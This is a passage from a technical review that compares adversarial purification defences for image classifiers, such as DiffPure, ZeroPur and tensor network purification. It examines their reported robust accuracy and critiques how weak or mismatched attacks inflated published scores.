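where x is the clean image, δ the perturbation, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on t*. Both of the terms that contain α grow with t*. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing, so it describes the harm done by the noise but not the benefit.

The result about distributions doesn't quantify how close they get at a given t*. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images are still centred about ten standard deviations apart at t* = 0.1. Anyone who knew the image and the perturbation could tell them apart almost every time. Reducing the gap to one standard deviation would take a t* of about 0.5, at which the noisy image would keep only 28% of the original's contrast.

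So at t* = 0.1 the noise alone can't be masking the perturbation. The denoiser must remove much of it by rebuilding what clean images usually contain, without any information about the perturbation itself. A perturbation that resembles real detail may therefore survive, which an attacker could exploit.

In Nie and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* grew, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, but with too much the model may turn a cat into a convincing picture of a dog. The best t* lay between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. Using a stronger attack, Lee and Kim found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) that robust accuracy kept rising until t* reached about 0.2.

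### The early scores and what happened to them

DiffPure's first results looked better than those of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same type without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-50, the figures were 40.9% and 37.9%. DiffPure also did well against unfamiliar attacks. It kept 55.0% accuracy under StAdv, which moves pixels instead of changing their brightness, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained on L∞ attacks.

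These attacks accounted for the purifier, but they needed the gradient through a long series of denoising steps, and storing every step takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient in constant memory by solving another equation backwards. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how closely a numerical solver retraces the denoising path.

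A purifier can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient directly through a shortened purifier, with five steps for example. They ran PGD for 200 steps, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws, and then ran the resulting images through the full purifier.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 for four purifiers: DiffPure, DISCO, GDMP, and the score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that pulls its output towards the input during denoising.

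| Purifier | BPDA | Adjoint method | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | – | 24.1% |
| Score-based purifier | 66.9% | – | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | – | 0% |

Attacks using direct gradients reduced DISCO's accuracy to zero. The score-based purifier's accuracy of 33.5% is close to Croce and colleagues' earlier result. *ADBM* (2024) later computed DiffPure's full gradient through all 100 denoising steps and measured 45.8%, so Lee and Kim's shortcut had caused little error.

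With the same gradient shortcut, AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.6%, 17 points above the PGD figure. For L2 perturbations of length 0.5, the results under the two attacks differed by only about two points, and DiffPure kept 79.5%. That budget is much smaller, however, since a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every colour value has an L2 length of 1.74.

The GDMP results show that testing with BPDA can badly mislead the designer of a purifier. Pulling the output towards the input preserves detail, and a pull based on structural similarity raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8%. Robust accuracy under BPDA was 74–76% with or without the pull, but under attacks using direct gradients it dropped from 38.4% without the pull to 6.9% with it. The pull brings back the adversarial perturbation because the input contains it.

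Much of the apparent benefit of randomness also disappeared, because random denoising had mostly been making the attack harder to carry out. Nie and colleagues had found that deterministic denoising kept only 39.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.6% for random denoising. In Lee and Kim's tests, the gap between the two was about eight points at t* = 0.1 and had vanished at 0.2.

Nie and colleagues also reported that DiffPure could strengthen an adversarially trained classifier, but Lee and Kim found that one such classifier scored 69.0% alone and 58.2% with the purifier.

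### Recovering some of the loss

Lee and Kim's own purifier runs eight rounds of noising and denoising, gentle at first and stronger at the end, and averages the predictions from ten runs. Under their attack on CIFAR-10, it reached 55.8% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure, but was still about ten points below the best adversarial training on the same architecture. On ImageNet at 4/255, it scored 42.2%, slightly above DiffPure's 38.7% and the 39.1% of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison, though the attack ran for only 20 steps. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, list 45.9% for *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), which also follows Lee and Kim's testing procedure.

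More recent designs change different parts of the method. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than DiffPure. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching, a related way of training a generator. *PurSAMERE* removes the randomness. The attacks differ between rows, so most of the results can't be ranked against one another.

| Purifier | Images and budget | Attack | Clean | Robust |
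|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 76.2% | 44.2% |
| NADD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, averaged over 20 draws | 90.2% | 59.5% |
| FlowPure, Gaussian version | CIFAR-10, standard settings | DiffHammer | 89.6% | 43.1% |
| PurSAMERE | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20-step BPDA, all noise known | 85.7% | 69.1% |

NADD adds so much noise that little of the picture is left, then pulls the denoising back towards the input, as GDMP does. Two changes are meant to keep the perturbation out. NADD pulls towards a random point a set distance from the input, and it stops pulling before the denoising ends. Stopping early matters most, as robust accuracy was close to zero when Nguyen and colleagues left the pull on until the end. Clean accuracy hardly changed as they added more noise, which suggests that the pull supplies most of the picture's content.

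Nguyen and colleagues call their 44.23% on ImageNet a record, two points above Lee and Kim. Their table is labelled AutoAttack, but its scores for rival purifiers are the ones Lee and Kim measured with averaged PGD. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 71.1% under AutoAttack and 59.5% under averaged PGD, so the choice of attack could easily explain the two-point difference on ImageNet. The label may be wrong, since the paper also describes a 20-step averaged PGD attack for ImageNet. The gain in speed is clearer, as NADD took 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image and Lee and Kim's eight rounds took 47.

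### With and without randomness

FlowPure comes in two kinds. One learns to move an attacked image x₀ to its clean partner x₁ along a straight line. Training picks a point between them, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and minimises

‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

where v is the network's estimate of the direction to travel. The other, the Gaussian version, learns to turn noise into clean images and purifies much as DiffPure does, with extra noise along the way.

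On CIFAR-10, the straight-line version of FlowPure trained on PGD images kept 92.2% accuracy under a defence-unaware PGD attack without lowering clean accuracy. It kept only 1.2% under DiffHammer, an attack that searches for the random denoising paths most vulnerable to a perturbation. DiffPure kept 40.6% under DiffHammer, 2.5 points less than FlowPure's Gaussian version. On CIFAR-100, neither DiffPure nor the Gaussian version got much above 16%.

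DiffHammer also changed the ranking of the purifiers. ADBM, which fine-tunes a diffusion model on adversarial images, beats DiffPure by 47.7% to 42.2% in the scores that Huang and colleagues quote. Collaert and colleagues measured 32.4% for ADBM, eight points below DiffPure.

Random purifiers have a further weakness if an attacker can submit the same image more than once. Collaert and colleagues submitted each image ten times and counted it as correct only if the system was right every time. DiffPure's accuracy under DiffHammer then fell from 40.6% to 17.7%. Even on clean images it fell from 90.0% to 73.7%, so about a quarter of them were mislabelled at least once in ten tries. Collaert and colleagues conclude that no current purifier is of practical use against an attacker with full access, and argue that research should concentrate on attackers who don't know about the purifier. That would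 raise published scores, but it relies on an assumption that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had rejected in 2019.

*PurSAMERE* avoids this weakness by always returning the same output for the same input. It searches near the attacked image for an x that minimises

R(x) = average over ξ of ‖ξ + σ · s(x + σξ)‖²

Here ξ is random noise, σ its strength, and −σs the model's estimate of ξ. R is low when the model can accurately estimate the noise added to an image, which tends to happen near peaks in the density of clean images. The method draws its noise samples once and keeps them fixed. It favours solutions whose neighbours also have a low R, because an isolated minimum may be an error in the model.

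Knowing the noise in advance helps an attacker a great deal. *PurSAMERE* quotes a study by Liu and colleagues in which DiffPure kept only 16.8% accuracy against such an attacker. The usual rules let the operator keep fresh random numbers secret, so this isn't DiffPure's score under those rules, but it indicates how heavily the method depends on that secrecy.

PurSAMERE's 69.1% robust accuracy was measured against an attacker who knew the whole defence but did not use the purifier's true gradients. The attack was BPDA, with the identity replacing the purifier in the gradient calculation, and it left 67.9% after 200 steps. Lee and Kim's purifier had scored 88.4% under BPDA but 55.8% under direct gradients, so PurSAMERE's true robustness could be far lower. An attacker could try Lee and Kim's shortcut on PurSAMERE by running the search over a few noise levels instead of all 232. Some of PurSAMERE's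 robustness may also come from retraining the classifier on purified images, as some of ME-Net's did.

### Perturbations that are not added to the image

Most purifiers are designed for attacks that add a small perturbation to each pixel. Blurring a road sign, sticking a patch on it or bending its outline can change many pixels by a large amount, yet the result may still look like a natural photograph. If it does, a prior that favours natural images is unlikely to correct it.

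Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, treat the attacked image as f(x, e), where x is the clean image, f a known type of change such as blurring, and e its unknown settings, such as the blur's exact shape. They estimate x and e together by minimising

‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(e) + λ₂ · ‖xₐ − f(x, e)‖²

The first term is small when a diffusion model's denoiser D can recover x from a copy with added noise σn, so it favours natural-looking images. The term φ(e) penalises large changes, and the last term requires x and e to reproduce the attacked image xₐ. The method alternates between improving x and e for 500 steps.

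The main test used GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. One version of NAPPure was given the type of change the attacker had used. Another, NAPPure-joint, allowed for all four types in the study (the three below and ordinary added perturbations).

| Attack on GTSRB | No defence | DiffPure | NAPPure | NAPPure-joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 57.4% | 61.5% | 86.9% | 76.2% |
| Patch | 13.7% | 46.3% | 74.2% | 57.2% |
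| Distortion | 1.6% | 21.9% | 51.4% | 37.4% |
| Average | 24.2% | 43.2% | 70.8% | 56.9% |

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where DiffPure averaged 50.7% over the same three attacks, NAPPure 63.8% and NAPPure-joint 54.1%. Much of the advantage therefore comes from knowing the type of change, and an attacker can choose a type that isn't on the list.

The absolute figures are probably too high. Nan and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but they measured 79.1% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with added perturbations of 8/255, while Lee and Kim had measured 46.8%. Nan and colleagues gave DiffPure a newer diffusion model, but that probably doesn't explain the 32-point difference. If their attack was weak against DiffPure, it may also have been weak against NAPPure.

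### Images unlike the training set

None of this tests the problem that internal priors were meant to solve. Researchers who applied diffusion purifiers to a new kind of image often trained a new diffusion model for it, as Lee and Kim did for SVHN's house numbers and Nan and colleagues did for traffic signs. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) cites a study of DiffPure on the classification of metastatic tissue. What that study shows about dataset shift depends on whether its diffusion model was trained on tissue images.

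Huang and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion v1.5, a large public image generator, to purification using attacked ImageNet pictures. They then applied the resulting purifier, DBLP, unchanged to CelebA-HQ portraits to protect three face-recognition networks against a ten-step PGD attack. DBLP is similar to an earlier purifier, OSCP.

| Defence | ArcFace | FaceNet | MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
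| None | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian blur | 2.8% | 51.4% | 2.8% |
| OSCP | 86.8% | 97.8% | 84.9% |
| DBLP | 82.4% | 98.8% | 91.0% |

The move from ImageNet to faces evidently did little harm. But Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous collection of captioned web images, which must include many faces, so portraits differed only from the images used in the last stage of training. The attack was also short and probably did not take the purifier into account. On ImageNet, DBLP's accuracy under AutoAttack was 74.8%, just three points below its clean accuracy, and a gap that small is more typical of attacks on the classifier alone.

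There is still good reason to expect broad training data to help. In the earlier example of a single image feature, a corrector trained on one dataset did more harm than good on the other. If half of the training images come from each dataset, the best linear corrector has an error of 0.23 on both, slightly less than the 0.25 of an uncorrected image, but it leaves 93% of the noise in place. A network that could identify the dataset from the rest of the picture could apply the right correction each time and reduce the error to 0.20 on both.

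A large diffusion model may do something like this, which would explain how it can handle faces, animals and street scenes without blurring them all towards one average. But it can only recognise kinds of image that its training data covered, and it must do so through the noise. The more noise a purifier adds, the more of the output comes from the prior. Invented texture does little damage to a holiday photograph, but on an X-ray the model could remove a small lesion or add a false one, and the classifier could not detect the change. Nie and colleagues warn that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, which could matter for stained tissue or for satellite images that show infrared light as red.

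Very large training sets therefore probably reduce the problem for everyday photographs, where the case for an internal prior was already weakest. Testing whether they also do so for specialised images would require comparing a general-purpose diffusion model, without further training, with a model trained on those images and with a single-image method, all under an attack that uses direct gradients.

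## Purifying one image without a generative model, 2024–2026

A few recent purifiers use no generative model. ZeroPur uses guidance from the classifier it protects, and tensor network purification (TNP) compresses each image separately. The TNP paper also tests a diffusion purifier on images from a dataset the purifier was not trained on, a test missing from most diffusion papers.

### How ZeroPur uses the classifier

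Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, started from an observation about blurring. When they blurred an attacked image, the classifier's internal features moved roughly towards those of the clean image, but the blur also destroyed detail that the classifier needed. ZeroPur therefore uses the blurred copy only to find a direction, in two stages:

1. Guided Shift blurs the current image x and compares its features F(x) with those of the blurred copy. It then changes x to make the two more alike: x ← x + η · sign(∇ₓ cos(F(x), F(blur(x)))), where cos is the cosine similarity and η the step size. It does this ten times.
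2. Adaptive Projection returns to the original input x₀ and takes 50 steps in the direction that Guided Shift found. If x_g is the output of the first stage, it looks for the x that maximises ⟨F(x) − F(x₀), F(x_g) − F(x₀)⟩, summed over several layers. A penalty on the overall change in features discourages it from moving clean images too far.

Both stages of ZeroPur keep every pixel within a fixed radius of its input value, normally 1.25 times the attacker's perturbation budget. ZeroPur needs no generative model because it makes only small corrections to an existing image and doesn't have to generate missing content.

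ZeroPur still depends on trained weights, because its features come from a classifier trained on a labelled dataset, and random weights would give no useful direction. Its prior is therefore external, although it comes from a network the operator already has. Reusing that network avoids a second source of dataset shift, since a classifier that doesn't work on a new kind of image would fail on it anyway. But Liu and colleagues tuned the weights in the second stage separately for each dataset and classifier, and the weight on the direction term was 67 times as large for CIFAR-10 as for ImageNet.

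### ZeroPur's scores and the blur baseline

Liu and colleagues tested ZeroPur against AutoAttack at 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with clean accuracy first.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 76.4 / 29.9% | 49.5 / 20.7% | 71.3 / 60.4% |
| Guided Shift alone | 49.6 / 58.8% | 30.4 / 34.4% | 63.4 / 65.7% |
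| ZeroPur | 92.6 / 69.6% | 52.5 / 41.4% | 71.9 / 67.1% |

ZeroPur's 67.1% on ImageNet was the highest robust accuracy in the comparison, which listed DiffPure at 40.9%. But a plain Gaussian blur scored 60.4%, about seven points below ZeroPur. An attacker who knew about the blur could compute exact gradients through it and would almost certainly push accuracy far below 60.4%. The attack therefore evidently targeted the classifier alone, so ZeroPur's lead over DiffPure means little.

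Guided Shift alone did better on attacked images than on clean ones in all three tests, which is another reason these figures cannot be true robust accuracy. The second stage repaired most of the damage to clean images on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it left clean accuracy 19 points below the unprotected ResNet-18's.

Liu and colleagues also attacked ZeroPur with BPDA on CIFAR-10, using the identity function to approximate it in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to about 40% with the ResNet-18 and 34% with a WideResNet, and hardly changed between 10 and 40 attack steps. They interpret this as stability, but an attack that uses a poor approximation can also stop improving early. ZeroPur starts from random noise, and they do not describe averaging the attack over that noise.

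Classifiers trained with heavy image augmentations, such as greyscale and solarisation, kept about 70% accuracy under the same BPDA attack. They classify blurred images more accurately, so ZeroPur can use a stronger blur. To get this benefit, an operator would have to retrain the classifier, which ZeroPur was meant to avoid.

Another attack used knowledge of the method in a different way. It maximised

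L(x′) + λ · cos(F(x′), F(blur(x′)))

where L is the classification loss. If the attacked image x′ and its blurred copy have the same features, Guided Shift has no direction to follow. Increasing λ made the attack weaker, and Liu and colleagues concluded that accounting for the defence wasn't worth an attacker's while. Their own BPDA results contradict this. As in SOAP's adaptive test, the added term ignored what the purifier would do to the image. The paper's conclusion is more cautious and acknowledges that ZeroPur is less effective against strong adaptive attacks.

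Choosing the radius is also difficult because an operator doesn't know the attacker's budget. Against an attack of 16 levels, accuracy was 54.8% with a radius of 20 levels but only 24.6% with a radius of 8. A radius that is too large does less harm than one that is too small. However, clean accuracy with a radius of 8 levels differed between tests, at 87.3% in those for an attack budget of 4 and about 92.5% in those for 8 and 16. Clean images contain no attack, so some other setting must have changed with the budget.

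*ReACT-CLIP* addresses a similar problem in defences for CLIP, which it found degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. It computes a drift score by comparing an image's features under strong and weak noise, and also uses this score to set how far to correct the image. The correction rule is calibrated once and stays fixed across datasets and attack budgets.

### Other repairs guided by trained networks

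Contrastive Spectral Rectification, by Nie, Zhang and colleagues, resembles ZeroPur but protects CLIP. It moves the image's features towards those of a low-frequency copy and away from those of the image as received. Moving away from the received image's features is a feature-space version of the step away from the input in Ding and colleagues' DIP defence.

Purification can also use the classifier's confidence. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, found that classifiers often mislabel attacked images with high confidence. Their method, REAL, changes the image until the prediction becomes uncertain, then until it becomes confident again. The second stage tends to strengthen whichever label is most probable, so the first must already have made the correct label the most probable. Attackers could also aim for low-confidence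 errors, as DeepFool tends to do, and Ma and colleagues weaken the correction for such images. Like SOAP, REAL needs a classifier trained jointly on a second task.

*Robust Overfitting Does Matter* uses a known flaw in adversarial training, the tendency of networks to overfit to FGSM. Its method runs FGSM on the incoming image at test time to counteract any unknown perturbation.

Other methods work on the network's features instead of cleaning the pixels. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the image slightly in several directions, realign the resulting features and average them. They report recovering up to 68.1% of the accuracy lost to an attack. The operation has a closed form, so an attacker could probably differentiate through it without BPDA.

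*CLIPure* (2025) cleans CLIP's representation of the image and reports 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on ImageNet. It describes one of its variants as the first purifier not based on a generative model, as far as its designers knew, although total variation minimisation, ME-Net and DIPDefend came earlier. Unlike them, CLIPure relies on what CLIP learned from a huge set of captioned images.

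### TNP: fitting an image from coarse to fine

TNP, which Lin, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025, returns to a purely internal prior. It has no trained weights and instead fits a compact format to each image.

The format is a quantised tensor train, which locates a pixel by repeated zooming. In a 256×256 image, an index i₁ picks one of four quadrants, i₂ picks a quarter of that quadrant, and so on through eight levels. The pixel's value is a product of small matrices, one per level:

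X(i₁, …, i₈) = A₁(i₁) · A₂(i₂) · … · A₈(i₈)

The rank is the largest permitted matrix size. At rank 1, every matrix is a single number, so 32 numbers describe all 65,536 pixels of a greyscale image. All four quadrants then show the same picture at different brightness. Higher ranks let the quadrants differ more.

TNP purifies an image as follows:

1. Enlarge the image to 256×256 pixels, whatever its original size.
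2. Shrink it by average pooling, which replaces each 2×2 block with its mean.
3. Fit a tensor train to the small image by gradient descent, using an existing method called PuTT.
4. Interpolate the result to the next resolution up and refine it there, continuing until it reaches full size.

An ordinary refinement would match the attacked image and so restore the perturbation. TNP instead minimises a loss with two terms. Leaving aside any weights, it is

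‖x_d − (y + δ*)‖₂ + ‖P(y_{d−1}) − y‖₂

where x_d is the attacked image at resolution level d, y the reconstruction being fitted, and P(y_{d−1}) the enlarged result from the level below. The term δ* is a made-up perturbation that TNP computes for itself. It keeps y from simply becoming a copy of the attacked image. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that δ* isn't the true perturbation, and the second term is there to hold y close to the coarser, supposedly cleaner version.

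If the two terms are squared and equally weighted, and the rank doesn't restrict y, the best y is halfway between x_d − δ* and P(y_{d−1}). Because the loss treats real detail and perturbation differently only through δ*, this y brings back half of any real detail missing from the coarse version, along with half of any perturbation that is missing from the coarse version and that δ* doesn't match.

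### Does pooling make a perturbation Gaussian?

Lin, Nguyen and colleagues justify the pooling with the central limit theorem. The average of many independent values is approximately Gaussian, and classical tensor methods suit Gaussian noise. They plotted the perturbations of ten images and found that the histograms became more bell-shaped as the images shrank.

If an attacker randomly adds or subtracts 8 levels at each pixel, average-pooling four pixels gives a change of −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8, with probabilities in the ratio 1:4:6:4:1. This distribution is roughly bell-shaped, and the typical change falls from 8 levels to 4. But if the attacker shifts all four pixels in the same direction, the mean change is still 8 or −8, so pooling neither shrinks the perturbation nor changes its histogram.

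A perturbation can have a perfectly Gaussian histogram and still harm the classifier, because the harm comes from how the pixel values are arranged, which a histogram doesn't record. Shuffling the pixels of any perturbation leaves its histogram unchanged, but the shuffled version no longer lines up with the classifier's weights and acts much more like random noise.

The main supporting experiment used independent random noise, to which the theorem applies by design. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues added four kinds of noise to a 1,024-pixel-wide test picture and fitted it 100 times. Pooling worked better than skipping pixels for the three non-Gaussian kinds but worse for Gaussian noise.

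The classification tests also used hardly any pooling. The stated settings enlarge each image to 256×256 and pool it only once, to 128×128. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so after enlargement each original pixel covers an 8×8 area, and each 2×2 pooling block falls inside one of these areas. The pooling therefore averages values that were already almost identical. Combining four original pixels would take four rounds of pooling. PuTT may pool further inside step 3, but it then returns to 128×128 by matching the attacked image.

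The low rank probably matters more. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues compared TNP with other tensor formats and with two neural networks on 512 CIFAR-10 images, under AutoAttack at 8/255 with an ordinary classifier. The last two columns show their average PSNR figures converted to typical differences in brightness levels.

| Method | Clean | Attacked | Output to attacked input | Purified clean to purified attacked |
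|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor train | 87.3% | 36.1% | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Tensor ring | 94.3% | 1.0% | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Quantised tensor train | 84.6% | 51.6% | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| Quantised tensor ring | 83.4% | 49.4% | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| PuTT | 80.9% | 44.1% | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| TNP | 82.2% | 55.3% | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| DIP | 90.4% | 38.3% | 6.0 | – |
| Masked autoencoder | 88.3% | 1.6% | 12.4 | – |

A quantised tensor train without coarse-to-fine pooling or TNP's new loss reached 51.6%. PuTT, which adds the pooling, scored seven points lower. TNP's loss more than made up the difference, but TNP's lead over the plain quantised train was 19 images out of 512, not much more than sampling error.

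*Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition* (2025) describes a related defence that compresses a network's features instead of its input, and its results also depend on rank. The defence worked best at ranks from 8 to 32, and performance dropped markedly above 96, where the features start to keep the perturbation. The gains were modest, with the share of attacked searches that returned the right top result on the Flickr30k image-retrieval test rising from 7.5% to 19.8%.

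A rank-limited quantised tensor train discards irregular perturbations but can keep repeating ones in full, so an attacker might get past the rank limit with a regular pattern. ME-Net's thresholding removed a fine checkerboard from a flat grey image, but a quantised tensor train reproduces the same checkered image exactly at rank 1, because every 2×2 block is identical. Enlarging the image by repeating pixels doesn't change this.

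### How much of the perturbation comes back

The DIP's outputs were 32.5 dB from the attacked images, or about 6 brightness levels. If the attack moved every value by the full 8 levels, the clean image is 8 levels from the attacked one. The distance from the output to the clean image is then at least

8 − 6 = 2 levels

This is a weak bound on image quality, since an error of 2 levels would be an excellent reconstruction. But the same figures also limit how much of the attack the DIP can have removed. Write the output as x + aδ + r, where x is the clean image, δ the perturbation, a the share of it that has returned, and r all other error, at right angles to δ. The mean squared distance to the attacked image is

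(1 − a)² · 8² + r² = 6²

where r now stands for the typical size of that error. So 1 − a is at most 6/8, and at least a quarter of the perturbation is still there. It can be as little as a quarter only if the DIP made no other errors at all. If its other errors were 5 levels, a would be about 0.59. On clean images the DIP's outputs were off by 6.3 levels, which suggests that nearly all of the perturbation had returned in the attacked ones. (AutoAttack may move some values by less than 8 levels. With an average of 7, the bounds would drop to 1 level and a seventh of the perturbation.)

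Stopping the DIP earlier would have lowered its clean accuracy and probably raised its accuracy under attack. TNP's 17-point lead therefore comes from comparing a method that smooths heavily with one that smooths lightly. DIPDefend would have been a fairer baseline, since its clean accuracy in Ding and colleagues' tests was about the same as TNP's here.

TNP's outputs lie more than 8 levels from the attacked images, so the bound is uninformative for them. The last column of the table shows that purifying a clean image and its attacked version gave results only 2.4 levels apart, compared with up to 8 before purification. TNP removed roughly nine tenths of the difference, measured by squared error, but the remainder still lowered the classifier's accuracy by 27 points.

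Changing the attacked image more does not guarantee correct classification either. The masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden patches, changed its inputs by 12.4 levels, more than any other method in the table, but the classifier got only 1.6% of the attacked images right after this processing.

### Moving a diffusion model from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

The dataset-shift test is the most valuable part of the TNP study. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues used DiffPure, with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, to protect a CIFAR-100 classifier. Both datasets consist of 32×32 colour photographs, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10. All attacks used AutoAttack at 8/255, and clean accuracy is again listed first.

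| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.78 / 0% | 81.86 / 0% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 92.16 / 67.73% | 73.85 / 39.18% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 diffusion model | 89.02 / 70.64% | 38.09 / 33.79% |
| TNP with adversarially trained classifier | 91.99 / 72.85% | 71.48 / 44.53% |
| TNP, apparently with ordinary classifier | 82.23 / 55.27% | 62.30 / 44.34% |

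DiffPure's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 38%. Clean accuracy is measured on unattacked images, so disputes about attack strength don't affect this result. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues think the diffusion model pushes every picture towards one of the ten kinds of object it was trained on.

Some of the fall must come from the harder task, since telling 100 classes apart requires more detail. TNP's results give a rough estimate of this effect. With what seems to be an ordinary classifier, TNP lost 12.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 19.6 on CIFAR-100, an increase of seven points. DiffPure's loss grew by about 38 points, from about 6 to 44, so most of its extra loss is probably due to dataset shift. The comparison doesn't include DiffPure with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, which would have settled the question.

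DISCO had transferred between the same two datasets in the opposite direction with little loss in performance. But DISCO makes only local corrections, and a narrow training set should matter more for a purifier that generates more new content. The result also provides little evidence about diffusion models trained on much broader collections, such as the one DBLP uses.

The figures under attack are less convincing. TNP's 44.53% beats DiffPure's 33.79%, but the adversarially trained classifier scored 39.18% with no purifier. Adding TNP raised that by 5.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

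The 44.34% would be better evidence for TNP if it came from an ordinary classifier, which has no robustness of its own. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues mark results from the adversarially trained classifier with an asterisk, and the lack of one here suggests that the classifier was ordinary. But that would mean switching to the adversarially trained classifier added 17.6 points under attack on CIFAR-10 and only 0.2 on CIFAR-100. They attribute the low CIFAR-10 score to overfitting, but don't explain why overfitting didn't also lower the CIFAR-100 score.

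TNP's results also varied with the ordinary classifier used. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 73.2% with a ResNet-50 and 55.3% with the WideResNet in the table. Under L2 perturbations of length 1, the ResNet-50 system kept 67.0% accuracy, compared with 19.2% for a network adversarially trained on L∞ attacks. On ImageNet at 4/255, TNP scored 42.8% and DiffPure 40.9%, a difference of about nine images if both were measured on 512 images.

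### Did the attacks run through TNP?

TNP took 12.39 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 14.10 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, compared with 1.49 and 5.11 seconds for a diffusion purifier. The classifier alone took 0.002 seconds on CIFAR-10. TNP's time hardly depends on the dataset because it enlarges every image to 256×256.

For one CIFAR-10 test, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues specify PGD with 200 steps and 20 random samples per step. On 512 images, an attack on the whole system would require

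200 · 20 · 512 · 12.39 s ≈ 25.4 million seconds

or about 294 days on one card. That covers only the forward passes. Processing images in batches would shorten it, and so would more cards. By contrast, attacking the classifier alone and purifying each finished image once would take under two hours. ZeroPur handles about 30 CIFAR-10 images per second with a ResNet-18, so an attack of the same size on it would need 19 hours of forward passes.

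Lin, Nguyen and colleagues give the number of steps and samples but don't say whether the gradients passed through TNP or, if not, what replaced it. *CLIPure* doesn't count an attack as adaptive if it builds no new computational graph during purification.

The scores with the adversarially trained classifier are consistent with an attack on the classifier alone. As in the weaker test of SODEF, TNP would then have received most of its test images unaltered, because AutoAttack failed on 67.7% of them. To reach 72.9%, TNP would have needed to correct only about a fifth of the images that the attack had caused the classifier to misclassify. This doesn't prove that the attack left out TNP, but an attack on the purifier and classifier together would have had to be very weak to leave the system more robust than the classifier by itself.

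No independent retest of TNP or ZeroPur seems to have appeared. A small one would be feasible even for TNP. Running 100 steps of BPDA on 100 CIFAR-10 images would take about 34 hours on one GPU, with the random seed fixed and a blur that matches TNP's smoothing replacing TNP in the backward pass.
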